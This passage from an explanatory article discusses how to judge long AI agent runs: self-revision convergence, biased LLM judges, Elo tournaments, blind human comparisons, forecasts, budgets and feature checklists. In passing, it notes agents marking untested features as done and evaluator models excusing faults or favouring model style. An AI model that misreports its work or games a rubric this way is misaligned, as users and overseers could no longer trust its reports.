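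Other studies show rising scores without any human check. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts of scientific papers ten times each. At the least random setting, the text stopped changing after an average of 2.6 rounds. A Gemini model compared three versions of each of ten abstracts, preferred the last version every time and gave it full marks for clarity, conciseness and style. But those marks come from another model, and, as with semantic early stopping, a text that has stopped changing isn't necessarily good.

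There are good reasons to doubt a model's preferences about writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol preferred model-written sections to the published sections of the same papers in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of cases. After the researchers adjusted the grading rubrics to favor expert writing, human sections scored higher on new papers too. The adjusted rubrics may measure good writing, or they may only penalize a model's style.

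Judges do better when the question is narrower. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compared a model's preferences with people's on 30 pairs of creative texts. The model and the people agreed on which text followed the instructions better 63 percent of the time, but on which was better written only 40 percent. With three possible answers (one text, the other or a tie), 40 percent isn't much better than guessing. The sample is small, but the difference supports breaking a vague standard into specific requirements where possible.

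Matching a rubric to human judgment also takes work. *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025) describes a method that improved a model's agreement with human graders but needed 200 essays that people had already scored. That may be reasonable for a school that grades thousands of essays, but not for someone who wants help with a single essay.

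### Ranking research ideas in a tournament

With a research idea, the real test may take months in a laboratory. Google's AI co-scientist, which the company announced in 2025, ranks its hypotheses by tournament in the meantime. A model compares two hypotheses, often through a simulated debate, and picks a winner. Each result changes the hypotheses' Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. Under the standard formula, the chance that A beats B is

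1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 200 points gives A a 76 percent chance.

The rating therefore measures how the judging model ranks each idea against the others in the pool, so one idea comes first even if all of them are bad. New ideas may overtake old ones because they're better or because the system has learned to present them more persuasively.

Google checked the ratings on difficult science questions with known answers, and higher-rated answers were more often correct. It also asked experts to assess the system's output on a small number of research goals, and they generally preferred it to other models' output. The experts' assessment is the more relevant check, because recognizing a good untested idea is harder than recognizing the right answer to an exam question. But it covered too few research goals to show how well the rating works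 in general.

A tournament can also produce a badly wrong ranking if its judge is biased. *LitReview Arena* (2026) had both experts and a model rank literature reviews. The experts put the human drafts first, but the model rated those drafts 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. By the standard formula, a human draft would win about one comparison in 280,000 against a GPT-5.2 review. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't have helped, because the model had the same bias in each one.

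### Comparing an early draft with a late one

Having people compare versions blind is a more direct way to find out whether a run has stalled, and the harness only has to save each version. Suppose an agent revises a 1,000-word essay 40 times overnight, and a model's rubric score rises from 6.0 to 9.1. In the morning, 20 readers compare the original with version 5, and another 20 compare version 5 with version 40. Each reader sees the two drafts in random order, without labels.

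| Comparison | Change in the rubric score | Readers who prefer the later draft, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original and version 5 | 6.0 to 7.8 | 17 |
| Version 5 and version 40 | 7.8 to 9.1 | 9 |

If readers had no preference, 17 or more of them would choose the later draft only about 0.1 percent of the time, so the first five rounds almost certainly helped. Nine out of 20 is about what chance would give. The rubric score rose by 1.3 points over the last 35 rounds, but the readers noticed no improvement. The user can go back to version 5 and, next time, check much earlier.

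Twenty readers are enough to rule out a large gain but not a small one. If 75 percent of all readers preferred version 40, the chance that nine or fewer out of 20 would choose it is 0.4 percent. If 60 percent preferred it, the chance is about 13 percent. The best draft might also be an intermediate version, so comparing version 5 with version 15 would be a sensible next step.

At ten minutes each, the 40 comparisons take less than seven hours of reading, which costs about $170 at the $25 an hour that Pan and colleagues paid their graders. This is far too much to spend after every round, but repeating the full set two or three times during a long run may cost less than the run itself.

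### Forecasts and fixed budgets

Another option is to predict something that can be checked later. A research idea might come with a prediction of an experiment's result, and a revised paper with a prediction that it will attract more readers. *APRES* comes close to this. An agent searched for a rubric whose scores predicted how many influential citations (those that engage seriously with a paper) each paper would have a year after publication. Models then revised papers to try to raise their scores on that rubric. Nobody has yet counted the revised papers' citations, so this shows only that the predicted number rose.

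The forecasts may not be very good. The best rubric's predictions were off by 1.92 citations on average, compared with nearly 5 for predictions based on human reviewers' scores. But the average paper in the dataset had only 2.07 influential citations. If the test papers were typical, predicting zero for every paper would have been off by 2.07 on average, which is almost as good as the rubric. The published error for always predicting the average is 5.3, but for typical papers it couldn't exceed about 4.1, so either the test papers were unusual or the figures measure different things.

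When no measure seems good enough, a harness can give the agent a fixed amount of time or money. Koshkin and colleagues' report writer stops after at most four rounds. That limit seems about right for revising text, since the crop scientists' scores peaked at the third or fourth revision. According to its *Architecture Design* page, the open-source library Agenter returns one result when the budget runs out and another when the work passes its checks.

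| Approach | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| List of checkable features | A test for each feature, and repeated tests to catch later breakage | It omits qualities that are hard to list, or the agent marks untested features as done |
| Written rubric and separate evaluator | Model fees in every round, and human time to correct the evaluator | The evaluator excuses faults or prefers a model's style |
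| Blind comparison by people | About $170 in the example | Readers miss small gains and hidden errors |
| Forecast checked later | Months of waiting | The answer comes too late to guide the run, and other causes affect it |
| Fixed budget | Only the budget | It stops good runs early and lets bad ones continue |

A harness could combine these approaches by checking a feature list after every session, running an evaluator after every stage and consulting human readers once or twice in the whole run, with a budget as the final limit.

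### Does a checklist replace the goal?

The main objection to a feature list is that it replaces the goal with whatever is easy to list. A person who asks for a chat application wants something pleasant and useful, but an agent could pass 200 checks with a program nobody enjoys using. A long list can also preserve early mistakes. In the talk AI Engineer reports, one of the Anthropic employees says lists of hundreds of features forced later sessions to carry out wrong design decisions.

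The objection is right that a fully passed list proves only that the application has the listed features. But in practice the alternative is usually an agent's or a user's general impression, which misses a lot. The single agent's game maker looked fine until someone pressed a key. Testing it against a list that included moving the character would have revealed the fault, provided that someone other than the builder ran the test.

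A list is also easier to correct than an impression. If a user finds a fault that no item covers, the harness can add an item and test for it from then on. When criteria are agreed before each stage, as in the 2026 harness, an early mistake doesn't have to affect the whole project.

It makes sense to treat the list as a minimum, so the agent continues until every item is finished and may need to keep working after that. For the music program, the evaluator can check whether the record button records, and a few people can listen to the songs.
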